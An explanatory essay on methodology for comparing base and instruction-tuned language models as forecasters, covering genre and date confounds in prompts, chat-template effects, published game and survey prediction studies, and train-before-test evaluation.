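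The direction of the bias depends on the genre. News favors unusual events, many of which are bad. Fiction needs trouble, so a landlord in a story is less likely than a real one to fix a broken boiler promptly. Testimonials report success, since a company has little reason to publish a customer's regret. Scientific papers have a similar slant. *Fantastic Biases (What are They) and Where to Find Them* (2024) notes that researchers tend to publish experiments that worked.

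The calculation for bakeries in newspapers works for any genre that covers real events. Let s be the chance that someone writes this kind of document after a bad outcome, divided by the chance after a good one. Then

odds of a bad outcome in the document = odds of a bad outcome in the world × s.

Suppose that 30% of tenants in the heating case are still without heating after a month. A case log that always records the follow-up has s = 1, so 30% of its cases end badly. If newspapers are again ten times as likely to report a case that ends badly, 81% of their reports end badly. If a company that sells the chatbot is four times as likely to publish a case that ends well, 10% of its testimonials end badly. A base model that predicts all three genres perfectly will give three different forecasts for the same tenant.

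The prompt need not name a genre for this to happen. The model's forecast is an average over the kinds of document that the opening x might belong to:

P(outcome | x) = Σ P(genre | x) · P(outcome | x, genre).

If an opening is equally likely to come from a case log or a news report, the forecast probability of a bad outcome is about 56%. A small change of style, such as putting the tenant's age after her name as newspapers do, can change how likely each source is and therefore change the forecast.

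A base model's predictions may be more pessimistic than those of its tuned version only because the base model is continuing a news report. If the test set happens to contain many failures, this pessimism may also make the predictions look realistic. A tuned model writes in the style of a helpful assistant, so its optimistic predictions may also come partly from the kind of text it is writing.

*Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that models may rate unlikely events too highly because texts discuss them so often. But Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022), in *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, asked models for the typical colors of objects and found signs that very large models overcome some of this bias. For example, a large model can learn that bananas are yellow even though texts rarely mention it.

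That result concerns what a model has learned, but a document-style prompt also determines what text should come next. A model may have learned the true rate of repairs from housing statistics, yet an eviction may still be the correct continuation of a news report. More capable models should distinguish genres better, so they may reproduce each genre's slant more faithfully.

Selection can even raise a model's score. BrainBench tests whether models can identify the results a journal printed, and the models learned from text that had gone through similar selection. Researchers deciding which experiment to run want to know what will happen whether or not anyone publishes it, and habits learned from selected text could be a disadvantage when predicting that.

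### The date of the document

If a document's opening has no date, the base model is left to combine information from different years. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) built about 20,000 questions whose answers had changed roughly five or more times since 2000. The largest Llama 2 base model had training data up to September 2022, but its answers best matched the facts of 2019. It scored 17.2 out of 100 for word overlap with the correct answers for 2022.

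Adding "as of year 2022, the answer is" to each question, along with five worked examples from that year, raised the score to 27.4. The original prompt also had five examples, though not time-sensitive ones, so the gain came from more than the answer format. The model had learned many of the newer facts, but the undated prompt did not elicit them. Ordinary instruction tuning didn't solve the problem, since Tülu 2, a tuned version of the same model, scored 16.2.

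More recent work finds that the year a model appears to assume depends on how it is measured. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used ten prompts to elicit the current year from OLMo 2 models trained on data up to 2023. The smaller base model averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years across the prompts, and the larger averaged 2016, with a standard deviation of 3.8 years. After supervised fine-tuning, both gave 2023 for every prompt.

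The researchers also inferred the year from grammar. After "In 1960 there", a model should assign a higher probability to "was", and after a future year it should assign a higher probability to "is" or "will". Across 13 base models, the switch came within about ten months of the end of the training data, on average. So these models had learned roughly when their data ended, even though the two OLMo 2 base models could not give the date consistently.

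An undated prompt can make a tuned model look more optimistic than a base model even when both have learned the same facts. In an invented example, 20% of new shops close within a year in normal times, but 60% of those that opened just before a pandemic did. A prompt describes a shop that opened "last spring". The base model gives a 20% chance that this was the pandemic spring, so it forecasts a 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 20% = 28% chance of closure. The tuned model's forecast is 20%, based on a recent, normal year.

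Putting a full date in the document may only partly solve the problem. Van Adrichem and colleagues tuned a small OLMo 2 model to use system prompts that name a year. In 351 trials, the year the model stated matched the prompt 94.6% of the time, but the year implied by its verb tense matched only 1.7% of the time. The test covered only tuned models, and most of its target years, which ran from 1900 to 2250, were far more extreme than a forecasting study would need. Still, a researcher should check that changing the date changes the forecast sensibly.

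Naming a year in the prompt can also introduce a bias. *Factual Knowledge in Language Models* (2025) examined how the probability of a fact changes with the year in the prompt. It attributes the pattern to training text, which mentions a fact more often with the years in which it began or ended. If so, a prompt that names a single year may suggest that something changed that year.

### Varying the document

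Researchers can check for these confounds by holding the facts fixed and varying the genre. They first list the facts and dates of the case, then write the case log, news report, forum post and testimonial so that each contains everything on the list and no other facts. If only the news report gives the tenant's age, a change in the forecast might come from the age rather than the genre.

All four can end with the same words, such as "On 3 December 2025, the heating in her flat was", so that the readout stays the same. The decision-token mass still needs checking in each genre. The openings must also fit either outcome, which rules out a headline such as "Chatbot advice backfires". When GPT-4 wrote additional test cases for BrainBench, its instructions included a similar rule: the rest of the abstract must not reveal which version was the original.

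Both models then receive every document. Whether to put the document inside the tuned model's chat template is a separate choice. In these invented results, 70% of tenants had working heating after a month. The table shows each model's mean forecast of working heating and its signed bias in percentage points.

| Document | Base | Tuned | Tuned minus base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case log | 68% (−2) | 76% (+6) | +8 |
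| News report | 25% (−45) | 58% (−12) | +33 |
| Forum post | 52% (−18) | 70% (0) | +18 |
| Testimonial | 90% (+20) | 86% (+16) | −4 |

The base model's forecasts range from 25% to 90% depending on the type of document, although the facts stay the same. This 65-point spread is about twice the largest gap between the base and instruction-tuned models. A researcher who used only news reports would call the base model deeply pessimistic, while one who used only testimonials would call both models optimistic, the base model slightly more so.

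The last column is where to look for an effect of tuning. The difference ranges from −4 to +33 points across the four genres, so no single figure describes it. Averaging the rows would not solve this, because adding another gloomy or cheerful genre would change the average. If the tuned model were about 15 points higher in every genre, the genre could hardly be the cause.

A model that gives every tenant the same forecast can have a small spread without being accurate, so each genre also needs a ranking score. Writing several openings per genre also helps, because a single news report may be unusually grim.

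The case log seems the safest choice, but only if the model treats it as a real log, in which the author records every outcome. Charities keep their files private, so many case logs in public text are probably samples from training manuals, written to illustrate a problem or a success. Before relying on any genre, a researcher can test it on past cases that have known outcomes and are too recent to be in either model's training data.

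## Crossing the model with the prompt format

A researcher must still decide whether to give the tuned model the four documents about the tenant inside its chat template. Each format favors one of the two models, but running both models in both formats shows how much the choice matters.

### Four scores instead of two

Suppose both models in a matched pair predict the same outcomes, first from plain-text prompts and then from prompts in the tuned model's template. These scores are invented, and higher is better.

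| | Plain text | Chat template | Effect of the template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.40 | 0.30 | −0.10 |
| Tuned | 0.35 | 0.50 | +0.15 |
| Tuned minus base | −0.05 | +0.20 | |

Three gaps could be mistaken for the effect of tuning. The native gap, 0.50 − 0.40 = +0.10, compares each model in its own format, as is usual. The plain gap, −0.05, is the effect of switching from the base to the tuned weights with a plain-text prompt. The chat gap, +0.20, is the effect of the same switch with the chat template. A study that ran only two of the four conditions could report that tuning helps a little, hurts a little or helps a lot, depending on which two it ran.

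It is tempting to divide the native gap into a part that comes from the weights and a part that comes from the format. With S(m, e) again standing for the score of model m under elicitation e, the researcher can change the weights first and the format second:

[S(tuned, plain) − S(base, plain)] + [S(tuned, chat) − S(tuned, plain)] = −0.05 + 0.15 = +0.10.

Or the format can change first:

[S(base, chat) − S(base, plain)] + [S(tuned, chat) − S(base, chat)] = −0.10 + 0.20 = +0.10.

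The total is the same on both routes, but the weights contribute −0.05 on the first and +0.20 on the second. Averaging the routes gives +0.075 for the weights and +0.025 for the format. This convention is usable, but no swap that a researcher could carry out would produce either number.

The routes disagree because the two factors interact. The template raises the tuned model's score by 0.15 and lowers the base model's by 0.10, a difference of 0.25. If that difference were zero, both routes would give the same split. Changing the scale, such as from accuracy to log odds, can remove some interactions but not this one. The tuned model scores below the base model in one column and above it in the other, and any scale that keeps better scores higher preserves both orderings.

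Interactions also take more data to detect than simple gaps. If the scores are accuracies on 400 questions, each has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The standard error is about 3.4 points for a gap between two independent scores and about 4.8 points for the interaction, which combines all four. The 25-point interaction would be clear, but the 5-point gap could easily be due to chance.

The two prompt formats aren't equally fair to both models. If the base model does worse inside the template, the unfamiliar tokens may be the cause, so a win there is stronger evidence for it than a win on plain text. For the tuned model, a win on plain text is the stronger evidence. The results are therefore most conclusive when the same model leads in both formats.

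### Base models in repeated games

Shapira and colleagues ran all four conditions with 120 pairs of models from 23 families, ranging from 135 million to 72 billion parameters. The models predicted what people did in four kinds of game.

In the bargaining games, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money, which may lose value for either of them with each round. In the persuasion games, a seller sends a message about a product's quality in each of 20 rounds and profits from every sale, so the buyer has to decide how far to trust the messages. In the negotiation games, a player who receives a price can accept it, reject it or leave for another trading partner. The matrix games are the prisoner's dilemma and Battle of the Sexes, each played for ten rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if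 both do. In Battle of the Sexes, the players want to coordinate but prefer different options.

For each decision, the prompt contained the rules, the participant's role and the history so far. The researchers took the model's probability for the affirmative choice, such as accepting or cooperating, and correlated these probabilities with the participants' decisions, coded as 1 or 0. The model with the higher correlation counted as the winner of its pair. These results are for each model in its native format, after the filters for decision-token mass and minimum correlation.

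| Game | Human decisions | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 1,788 | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 3,180 | 32 | 4 |
| Negotiation | 1,182 | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 3,900 | 81 | 13 |
| All | 10,050 | 213 | 22 |

The highest correlations in bargaining were about 0.45, which is better than it seems, because even a forecaster who knows the exact probability of each decision can't predict every outcome. If half of the offers each have a 30% chance of being accepted and the other half a 70% chance, a forecaster who knows these probabilities gets a correlation of only 0.40, which is the standard deviation of the probabilities (0.20) divided by that of the decisions (0.50).

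Win counts don't show how far apart the models were. In bargaining, the median difference in correlation was 0.22 for models with fewer than 3 billion parameters and 0.36 for those with at least 14 billion. The corresponding medians were 0.35 and 0.43 in negotiation, but only 0.04 and 0.11 in the matrix games, so most of the 81 wins there were probably narrow.

### The same format for both models

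The base models won 5.0 times as often as the tuned ones when both received the same plain text, and 5.3 times as often when both received the prompt in the tuned model's template, a format the base models were never trained on. Shapira and colleagues conclude that the advantage comes from the weights and not from the prompt format.

The controls support the direction of that conclusion better than its size. The base models' share of wins was 91% in the native comparison, 83% with plain text for both and 84% with the template for both. The tuned model did better without the template and the base model did worse with it, so the template seems to have hurt both at this task. The native comparison, though it looks like the fairest, therefore seems to have given the base models an extra advantage. However, the paper reports the controls only as ratios, and some of the drop could come from a change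 in which pairs passed the filters.

The standard prompt puts the model in the participant's place, so a tuned model might give the move it would recommend instead of predicting the participant's. In bargaining and negotiation, the researchers therefore also asked directly what a participant had decided. Base models predicted better in 105 of the 108 comparisons with this prompt. They won by 98 to 4 when the prompt described someone who values fairness and by 100 to 6 when it described someone selfish. Across the ten wordings that gave enough data, they won 959 of 1,003 comparisons, so the result doesn't depend on one choice of words.

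### Where tuned models win

The tuned models did better when there was no history of earlier choices. One test used 2,416 matrix games that people played only once, with about 93,000 decisions. Tuned models won 57 of 71 comparisons, or 4.1 to 1, and led on all 12 types of game. In another test, people chose between two lotteries in each of 1,001 problems, and tuned models won by 62 to 28, or 2.2 to 1. In both tests the models predicted the share of people who made each choice, so the correlations aren't comparable with those for single decisions.

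The pattern also appeared within the repeated games. In the first round, tuned models won by 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion. From the second round on, base models won by 82 to 4, 56 to 1 and 31 to 8, respectively. Of the three first-round leads, only the one in bargaining is too large to be plausible as chance (p = 0.002, against 0.28 in negotiation and 0.21 in persuasion).

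These reversals count against the simplest explanation of the main result, that tuning damaged the model's knowledge of people in general. If it had, the tuned models should have lost everywhere. Shapira and colleagues infer that the knowledge survives and that tuning changes which behavior the model expresses. They found some direct support in the one-shot games, where they compared the forecasts with the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. People's choices had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium. The average correlation for forecasts was 0.41 for the tuned models and 0.28 for the base models, so tuning moved forecasts toward the equilibrium in games where people's choices were also fairly close to it.

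The correlations for individual pairs also suggest that the knowledge survives. In bargaining, the base version of Llama-3-70B had a correlation of 0.35 with people's decisions, and the tuned version had a correlation of −0.36. Reversing the tuned model's forecasts would give a correlation of 0.36, so they contain about as much information as the base model's. The tuned model distinguished between offers but gave higher probabilities of acceptance to those that people tended to refuse. Overconfidence alone is unlikely to explain this, because it exaggerates a forecast without changing its direction. Llama-3.1-70B showed a similar reversal, from 0.39 to −0.27.

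The reversals could also come from tuned models making poor use of the game's history, rather than from a bias toward approved behavior. Sorensen and colleagues found that tuned models often made poorer use of new information in the prompt. The prompt for a repeated game contains a lot of such information, while the prompt for a first round, a one-shot game or a lottery contains none, so both explanations predict the same reversals. One prompt variant removed the dialogue history, which might have helped to distinguish the two explanations, but no more than five pairs passed the filters. Another test would replace each participant's history with someone else's. A model that relies on the history should then predict much worse, and one that ignores it should predict about as well as before.

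The reversals are also less certain than the main result. Shapira and colleagues report the same-format controls only for the repeated games, so the template may have helped the tuned models elsewhere. For the one-shot games, the paper's appendix and main text conflict without explanation. In the appendix, every model's correlation with people's choices is within 0.2 of zero, so no pair could have passed a filter that requires at least one correlation of 0.3, yet the main text counts 71 valid pairs. The lottery correlations look normal, but the reversal there depends on the model family. Among the 32 Qwen pairs, the base model had the higher correlation in 21 and the tuned model in 8, with three ties after rounding. The tuned models' overall lead on lotteries comes from the other families.

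### What the game results leave open

All of these forecasts are token probabilities from a single pass through the model, with no written reasoning. The four conditions cross the weights with the template but all use this readout, so they can't show whether a tuned model would do better if it wrote down what percentage of people would accept, as tuned models did in the readout test by Hu and colleagues.

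Correlation also ignores calibration. Suppose people accept 30% of low offers and 60% of high ones. A model that predicts 80% and 90% gets the same correlation as one that predicts 30% and 60%, although its signed bias is +40 points if the two kinds of offer are equally common. A base model can therefore win every comparison while greatly overpredicting acceptance. For the same reason, the win counts in the repeated games don't test whether tuned models overpredict cooperation, as a normative bias should make them do. Comparing each model's average forecast with how often people cooperated would test this.

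The statistical test overstates the evidence. It treats the 235 comparisons as independent and gives a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that chance produced the result. But 97 of them involve Qwen models, which share much of their training, and some models appear in two pairs. The tuned CodeLlama-7B, for example, is paired with both the ordinary base version and one specialized in Python, and it can't have been tuned directly from both. Every model also predicts the same decisions, so an unusual group of participants would affect all the results.

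A more cautious test counts families instead of pairs. Base models won most comparisons in each of the seven largest families, which would happen by chance once in 128 times if the families were independent. That is still good evidence, and no single family is responsible for it. Without Qwen, the base models' lead grows from 9.7:1 to almost 19:1 (131 wins to 7).

Finally, the human participants were playing against language models. In the first three kinds of game, the interface gave the opponent a name such as Alice and didn't mention that it was a model. In the matrix games, participants knew that they might face a person or a machine, and the experimenters had generated the opponent's moves beforehand with GPT-4. Human opponents may bluff more and be less polite, and it isn't clear whether that would favor the base model or the instruction-tuned one as a predictor.

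### When people disagree

Hu and colleagues found more favorable results for tuning on single questions. They tested 45 models on 20 datasets of surveys, moral dilemmas, risky choices and other tasks, asking each model to predict how a group of people had divided over the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, scored highest with 40.8 out of 100, which means its error was about 40% smaller than that of guessing an equal split. Ten models scored below zero, so they did worse than that guess.

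The larger tuned models generally did better than their base models. Qwen2.5-72B scored 27.6 after tuning and 13.3 before, and Qwen2.5-32B scored 23.8 and 12.3. Smaller models often did worse after tuning. The base versions of OLMo-2 7B and 13B beat their tuned versions, and the tuned 7B model scored −21.4, far worse than an equal split. In the repeated games, by contrast, the base models' advantage grew with size. The readout may explain some of the difference, because a tuned model in this benchmark has to write a set of percentages, which is harder for a small model than assigning a probability to the next token.

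The datasets contain only self-contained questions and no multi-round games. Shapira and colleagues also found that tuned models did better when there was no history, so the two studies conflict less than they first appear to.

Which version did better also depended on how much people disagreed. Hu and colleagues measured disagreement with normalized entropy. If a share pᵢ of the group chose answer i out of k, this is

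H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ / log k,

which is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the answers split evenly. They grouped the questions by H and averaged the change in score from base to tuned over 13 pairs. Tuning raised scores by up to 40 points on questions with strong agreement and lowered them on the most divisive ones. The gain fell almost in a straight line as disagreement rose (r = −0.942) and reached zero at an entropy of about 0.8. With two answers, that corresponds to a 76–24 split. Averaging over many questions removes most of the scatter, so the correlation doesn't mean that disagreement predicts the gain this well on a single question.

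Hu and colleagues attribute the pattern to the two training objectives. Pretraining encourages a model to cover the whole range of answers people give, while preference training lets it concentrate on one answer that earns a high reward.

This pattern can appear even if the two models have learned the same things about people. Suppose half of a dataset's questions split people 90–10 and the other half split them 50–50. On every question, both models favor the same answer, which is the popular one on the 90–10 questions. The base model always gives that answer 60%, and the tuned model 80%. The benchmark divides each error by the average error of always predicting 50–50, which is 0.2 on this dataset, so the scores are as follows.

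| Questions | Base, always 60% | Tuned, always 80% | Tuned minus base |
|---|---|---|---|
| People split 90–10 | −50 | +50 | +100 |
| People split 50–50 | +50 | −50 | −100 |
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A fixed rule that replaces 60% with 80% would turn the first model's forecasts into the second's. The downward slope is therefore evidence that tuned models make more concentrated forecasts, not that they have lost information about how people disagree. The concentration still matters in practice, because anyone who uses the forecasts without correcting them gets the errors too.

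### Splitting the effect of tuning

To separate the benefit of tuning from the cost of concentration, Hu and colleagues used mediation analysis. This method divides the effect of a change into an indirect part, which works through some measured quantity, and a direct part, which is everything else. In its simplest form, let T be 1 for a tuned model and 0 for a base model, and let E be the entropy of the model's forecast. The researcher estimates two equations:

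E = e₀ + a·T,

score = s₀ + c·T + b·E.

Tuning changes the entropy by a, and each unit of entropy changes the score by b, so the indirect effect is a·b. The direct effect is c. Hu and colleagues report an indirect effect of −1.74 points and a direct effect of +6.46, for a total gain of 4.72. They suggest the direct effect probably comes from better instruction-following.

The change of readout is another possible explanation, because the benchmark switches from token probabilities to stated percentages whenever T goes from 0 to 1. If the mediation analysis uses the scores from the main comparison, no regression can separate the effect of the readout from that of T, and the +6.46 includes both. The readout test suggests that the readout's share could be large. The indirect effect would have a similar problem, because the entropy of a model's stated percentages, such as "65 and 35", can differ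 from the entropy of its token probabilities. Repeating the analysis with token probabilities from both models would show how much of each effect remains.

The indirect effect also depends on which questions the benchmark includes. Lower entropy improves predictions when people agree and worsens them when they don't, so −1.74 is an average of gains and losses. A benchmark with more questions on which people agree could produce a positive effect for the same models.

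### Predicting where someone will look

In the study of games, the template made the tuned models' predictions worse. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (Trott, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) found a small effect in the other direction. It tested 41 models, 20 base and 21 tuned, on a task psychologists use to study how people reason about each other's beliefs. In one passage, David puts some wine in the garage and goes out, and Marta moves it to the fridge. The passage ends "David thinks the wine is in the", and the model should give "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". In the matching version, David sees Marta move the wine, so the correct answer is "fridge".

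All the models first received the same 192 passages as plain text. The 613 human participants, who each completed one passage, were right 82.7% of the time. The best model scored 74.5% and the average across models was 56.4%, compared with 50% for guessing. Since the tuned models averaged 59.4%, the base models must have averaged about 53%.

That 6-point gap can't be attributed to tuning, because the two groups are not matched. The base group includes the Pythia family, which has no tuned versions in the study. When Trott and colleagues accounted for model size and the amount of training data, tuning made no significant difference to accuracy, but accuracy rose by about 8 points for each tenfold increase in parameters. The same pattern held for how closely a model's answers matched people's, including their mistakes.

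Because plain text might be unfair to the tuned models, the researchers ran those models again in their own templates. The new prompt contained the question "Where does David think the wine is?" followed by the start of the reply. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62% (p = 0.03), but the best models didn't improve. The plain-text format therefore obscured little, if any, of the tuned models' knowledge.

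The rerun changed the wording along with the template, so the gain could come from either. Wording affects answers on this task, since both people and models were more likely to choose the original location after "thinks" than after "looks for". Trott and colleagues also illustrate a version that puts the original unfinished sentence inside the template. Its accuracy would help separate the effects of the two changes, but they report accuracy only for the other two versions. The base models also didn't get the question. If it had raised their accuracy by 3 points too, the gap between the groups would have stayed the same.

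### What the template does by itself

A study can also hold the weights fixed and change only the format. Yun, An and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Format*, had five tuned models complete stories, answer questions and invent headlines, once with the full chat template and once with only the instruction. To measure variety, they converted each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated the average distance between replies to the same prompt. For headlines and recommendations, they measured how evenly the replies covered different topics, places or books.

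The template reduced variety in 41 of 45 comparisons. On one set of short stories, the average distance between Llama-3-8B's replies was 0.19 with the template and 0.38 without it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the figures were 0.18 and 0.37. When the researchers asked for a random piece of news 1,024 times, the replies to the plain instruction covered sport, health, politics and other topics, while the replies with the template were overwhelmingly about science. Raising the sampling temperature increased variety in both formats, but much less with the template.

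The prompt format matters for a consequence simulator that writes many stories about the same decision. In a hypothetical example, a tuned model writes stories about a shop, which closes in 30 of 100 stories when the prompt is plain text and in 5 of 100 when the same words are inside the model's chat template. A researcher who compared only the second figure with a base model's would wrongly attribute the optimism to the tuned model's weights alone, although it appears only with the template.

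To reveal this, the plain condition has to drop the whole chat format, including the labels for the user and the assistant as well as the special tokens. Yun and colleagues also tried a template with meaningless markers in place of the real ones, and a prompt that had ordinary user and assistant labels but no special tokens. Both gave less variety than the bare instruction.

More variety doesn't necessarily mean better forecasts. In a separate test, a reward model picked the best of up to 32 replies to each request. Replies written inside the template won more often, so some of the extra variety without the template may come from replies that don't address the request. The tuned model's stories about shops, written with and without the template, need checking against real closures.

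### Three of the four conditions

Yun and colleagues left base models out of their main tests of variety but included one in a later experiment on accuracy. They applied supervised fine-tuning with a chat template to a 3-billion-parameter Llama base model, then tested the tuned model with and without the template. If they gave the base model plain prompts, the experiment covers three of the four conditions. The scores are percentages.

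| Test | Base, plain | Tuned, plain | Tuned, template | Change from weights | Change from template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 54.1 | 48.8 | 48.7 | −5.3 | −0.1 |
| WebQuestions (short facts) | 9.2 | 8.9 | 3.5 | −0.3 | −5.4 |
| WSC273 (what a pronoun refers to) | 81.7 | 79.1 | 74.0 | −2.6 | −5.1 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 26.2 | 23.9 | 39.4 | −2.3 | +15.5 |

In a native comparison, the tuned model scores 5.4 points lower than the base model on MMLU and 5.7 points lower on WebQuestions. Yun and colleagues suggest, from both losses, that tuning may impair factual recall. But only the MMLU loss appears when the weights change and the prompt format stays the same. On WebQuestions, the tuned model does almost as well as the base model on plain text and loses more than half of its score when the template is added, so the facts are evidently still in the weights. On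 GSM8K, the whole gain from tuning depends on the template, and a researcher who tested both models on plain text would have missed it.

This split changes the weights first and then adds the template. The base model has no score inside the template, so the split can't be calculated in the other order, and the interaction between weights and template remains unknown. The experiment also covers only one small model and one kind of tuning, with no preference stage. WSC273 has only 273 problems, so its standard errors are about 2.5 points and neither part of the loss on it is certain.

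In the same experiment, Yun and colleagues trained another copy of the base model on the same requests and replies, but as plain text with no markers or labels. This avoids the mismatch in formats because plain text is the native format of both models, so two conditions are enough. Compared with the base model, this copy scored 3.1 points lower on MMLU, 0.7 lower on WebQuestions and 4.4 lower on WSC273, but 17.4 higher on GSM8K. Its replies were about as varied as those of the first tuned model without the template.

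Researchers usually can't do this with a developer's released model, because they would have to repeat the developer's tuning, including the preference stage that may create the suspected optimism. Using a common format also doesn't make the models equally prepared for the test, because only the copy was trained beforehand to answer thousands of requests.

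## Training both models on the task before the test

An instruction-tuned model has usually been trained on many questions, while its base model's training may have included few in the same form. This *task familiarity* can raise a model's score without adding to its knowledge of the subject. Researchers can equalize it with *train-before-test*, which means giving every model the same training on the task before comparing them. Worked examples in the prompt also reduce the difference, but four or five examples are far fewer than the thousands a tuned model may have been trained on.

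### Older and newer base models

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, developed the method to compare base models of different ages. They tested 56 of them, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters, and fitted an equation for accuracy A:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θ·N + r.

Here C is the computation used in pretraining, r is the accuracy of random guessing, and c is the amount of computation below which models only guess. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for earlier ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models at equal computation. θ was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

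The researchers then trained all 56 models on the same data: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks to prepare for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems to prepare for GSM8K. Afterwards, θ was close to zero on both tests. The older models gained far more from the training than the newer ones, and some that had scored at chance improved by more than ten points.

Changing the form of the questions gave more direct evidence that the newer models were better at the task and didn't simply know more. On MMLU, models normally answer with the letter of an option. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared the likelihood of each answer's text, the newer models' lead disappeared without any training on the task. Two other benchmarks, ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (everyday events), normally use likelihoods, and newer models had no significant lead on them. Rewriting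 their questions with lettered options produced a lead about as large as the one on MMLU. Training every model on the practice questions for MMLU removed this lead, although those questions came from other tests.

A matched pair could show the same pattern. If tuning has given a model practice with lettered options, it may forecast better than its base model in that format, but not when the researcher reads the likelihoods the models assign to each outcome.

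Equal training makes models equally familiar with a task only if practice eventually stops helping and the training is long enough to reach that point. Otherwise a model that started ahead stays ahead. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues infer that their training was long enough because the older models caught up with the newer ones. Training reduced the newer models' lead less when the practice questions were less like the test questions. On MMLU-Pro, which has ten options per question, the lead shrank by only 19%, and most of the practice questions had four options. When the researchers cut the test questions to four options, the lead that remained after training fell from 2.4 points to 1.6 and was no longer significant.

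They repeated the main experiment with 36 instruction-tuned and chat models, again comparing older models with newer ones, and found the same pattern. They did not compare each tuned model with its own base model.

### What happens to matched pairs

In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested 61 models, including 24 matched pairs. They trained each model separately for each of 24 benchmarks, then checked whether the benchmarks ranked the models in the same order. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. The average τ rose from 0.52 without training to 0.76 with it. Ignoring ties, this means two benchmarks agreed on an average of 88% of model pairs, up from 76%. Putting five worked examples in the prompt instead of training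 the models raised the average τ only to 0.61.

Much of this agreement comes from large models beating small ones, which doesn't help in comparing a matched pair, where both models are the same size. Among models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, τ rose only from 0.19 to 0.28, so two benchmarks still ranked more than a third of the model pairs in opposite orders.

The rankings on NQ-Open, a set of factual questions that models answer in their own words, are more informative about tuning. Without training on the task, the base version of Gemma-2-9B ranked 1st and the tuned version 17th, while the base and tuned versions of Qwen2.5-14B ranked 2nd and 24th. After training, the Gemma models ranked 1st and 2nd and the Qwen models 3rd and 4th. Across all 24 pairs, the average distance between a base model and its tuned version fell from 12 places to 5. These ranks are approximate because models with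 statistically indistinguishable scores can swap places in the published ranking.

Training on other factual questions probably didn't teach the tuned models the answers they had been getting wrong. Many of their answers were probably already correct but in a form that the scoring software marked as wrong, such as a full sentence instead of a name. So the tuned model in a pair can be the one that is unfamiliar with the test's format.

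Zhang and colleagues also combined the 24 benchmarks into a single score. After training, the base and tuned versions ranked within two places of each other in 18 of the 24 pairs. The base version ranked higher in 17 pairs, but that could be chance. The tuned models had a slight advantage because the researchers tried each one with and without its chat template and kept whichever format did better on separate validation questions.

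The same study adds to the evidence that a tuned model's perplexity is a poor guide to its ability. Before any benchmark training, the researchers measured each model's perplexity on encyclopedia articles, forum questions and research abstracts from 2025. Perplexity was a good predictor of how base models ranked after training, with an average τ of 0.78, but a weaker one for tuned models, with an average of 0.51.

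### Practice without a training set

The choice of training data in train-before-test can matter as much as the choice of model. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small mathematics model, on 1,000 examples from each of four collections of worked solutions. Its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the collection. Two researchers who each trained both models of a pair could therefore disagree about how good the models are, just because they chose different training data.

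Their alternative uses reinforcement learning and almost no labeled data. It begins with one question whose answer is known. The model writes 32 responses, and software gives each a reward r for a correct final answer. Training then makes a response more or less likely according to its advantage over the others in the group,

advantageᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

If all 32 responses are right or all are wrong, the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. For MATH500, Wang and Heckel picked the labeled problem from the easiest level, which makes it more likely that some responses will be right. Repeated training on this problem teaches the model how to set out an answer.

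The next stage uses the test questions, but not their answers. The model again writes 32 responses to each question. The software finds the most common final answer, treats it as correct and rewards the responses that gave it. This continues for 300 steps of four questions each, and then the researchers test the model.

Training on the test questions could raise accuracy on those questions alone. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half. Accuracy on the two halves was nearly the same, so the models had not just adapted to particular questions. The choice of labeled problem changed the results by less than one point.

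The main experiment compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that various groups had trained further in mathematical reasoning. In published scores, the tuned versions led by an average of 27.07 points. After all the models had gone through both stages, the gap almost disappeared. Only DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from a stronger model's output, kept a consistent advantage. Its lead makes the method more credible, because it shows that the training does not erase every difference between models.

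The result for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters is more extreme. On MATH500, the starting model's published score was 0.6% and the tuned version's was 50.0%. After the two stages, they scored 40.5% and 46.3%, so the gap shrank from 49.4 points to 5.8. But the published scores come from other groups' tests, and Wang and Heckel used their own prompts and settings. The tuned model's drop of nearly 4 points suggests the conditions differed, so some of the starting model's rise may come from a better prompt rather than the training.

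### Eliciting or teaching

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task. But developers made several of the tuned versions with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, and the two-stage method gives the base model the same kind of training. If the base model then catches up, the original tuning may still have improved reasoning, and the method may have produced the same improvement with little training.

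The method supplies very little information. Apart from one answer, the training signal comes from the model's own responses. A majority vote rewards only the answer the model already gives most often, so it cannot supply a fact that the model never produces. Suppose a model writes the right answer 40% of the time and spreads the other 60% over many wrong ones. Training on the majority answer could raise its accuracy on that question to nearly 100%, even though the right answer was already its most common one. Whether to call this eliciting or teaching depends on what a study is meant to measure. The training gives the model no new information about the question, but it changes the probabilities the model assigns to different answers, which are what a study of forecasts measures.

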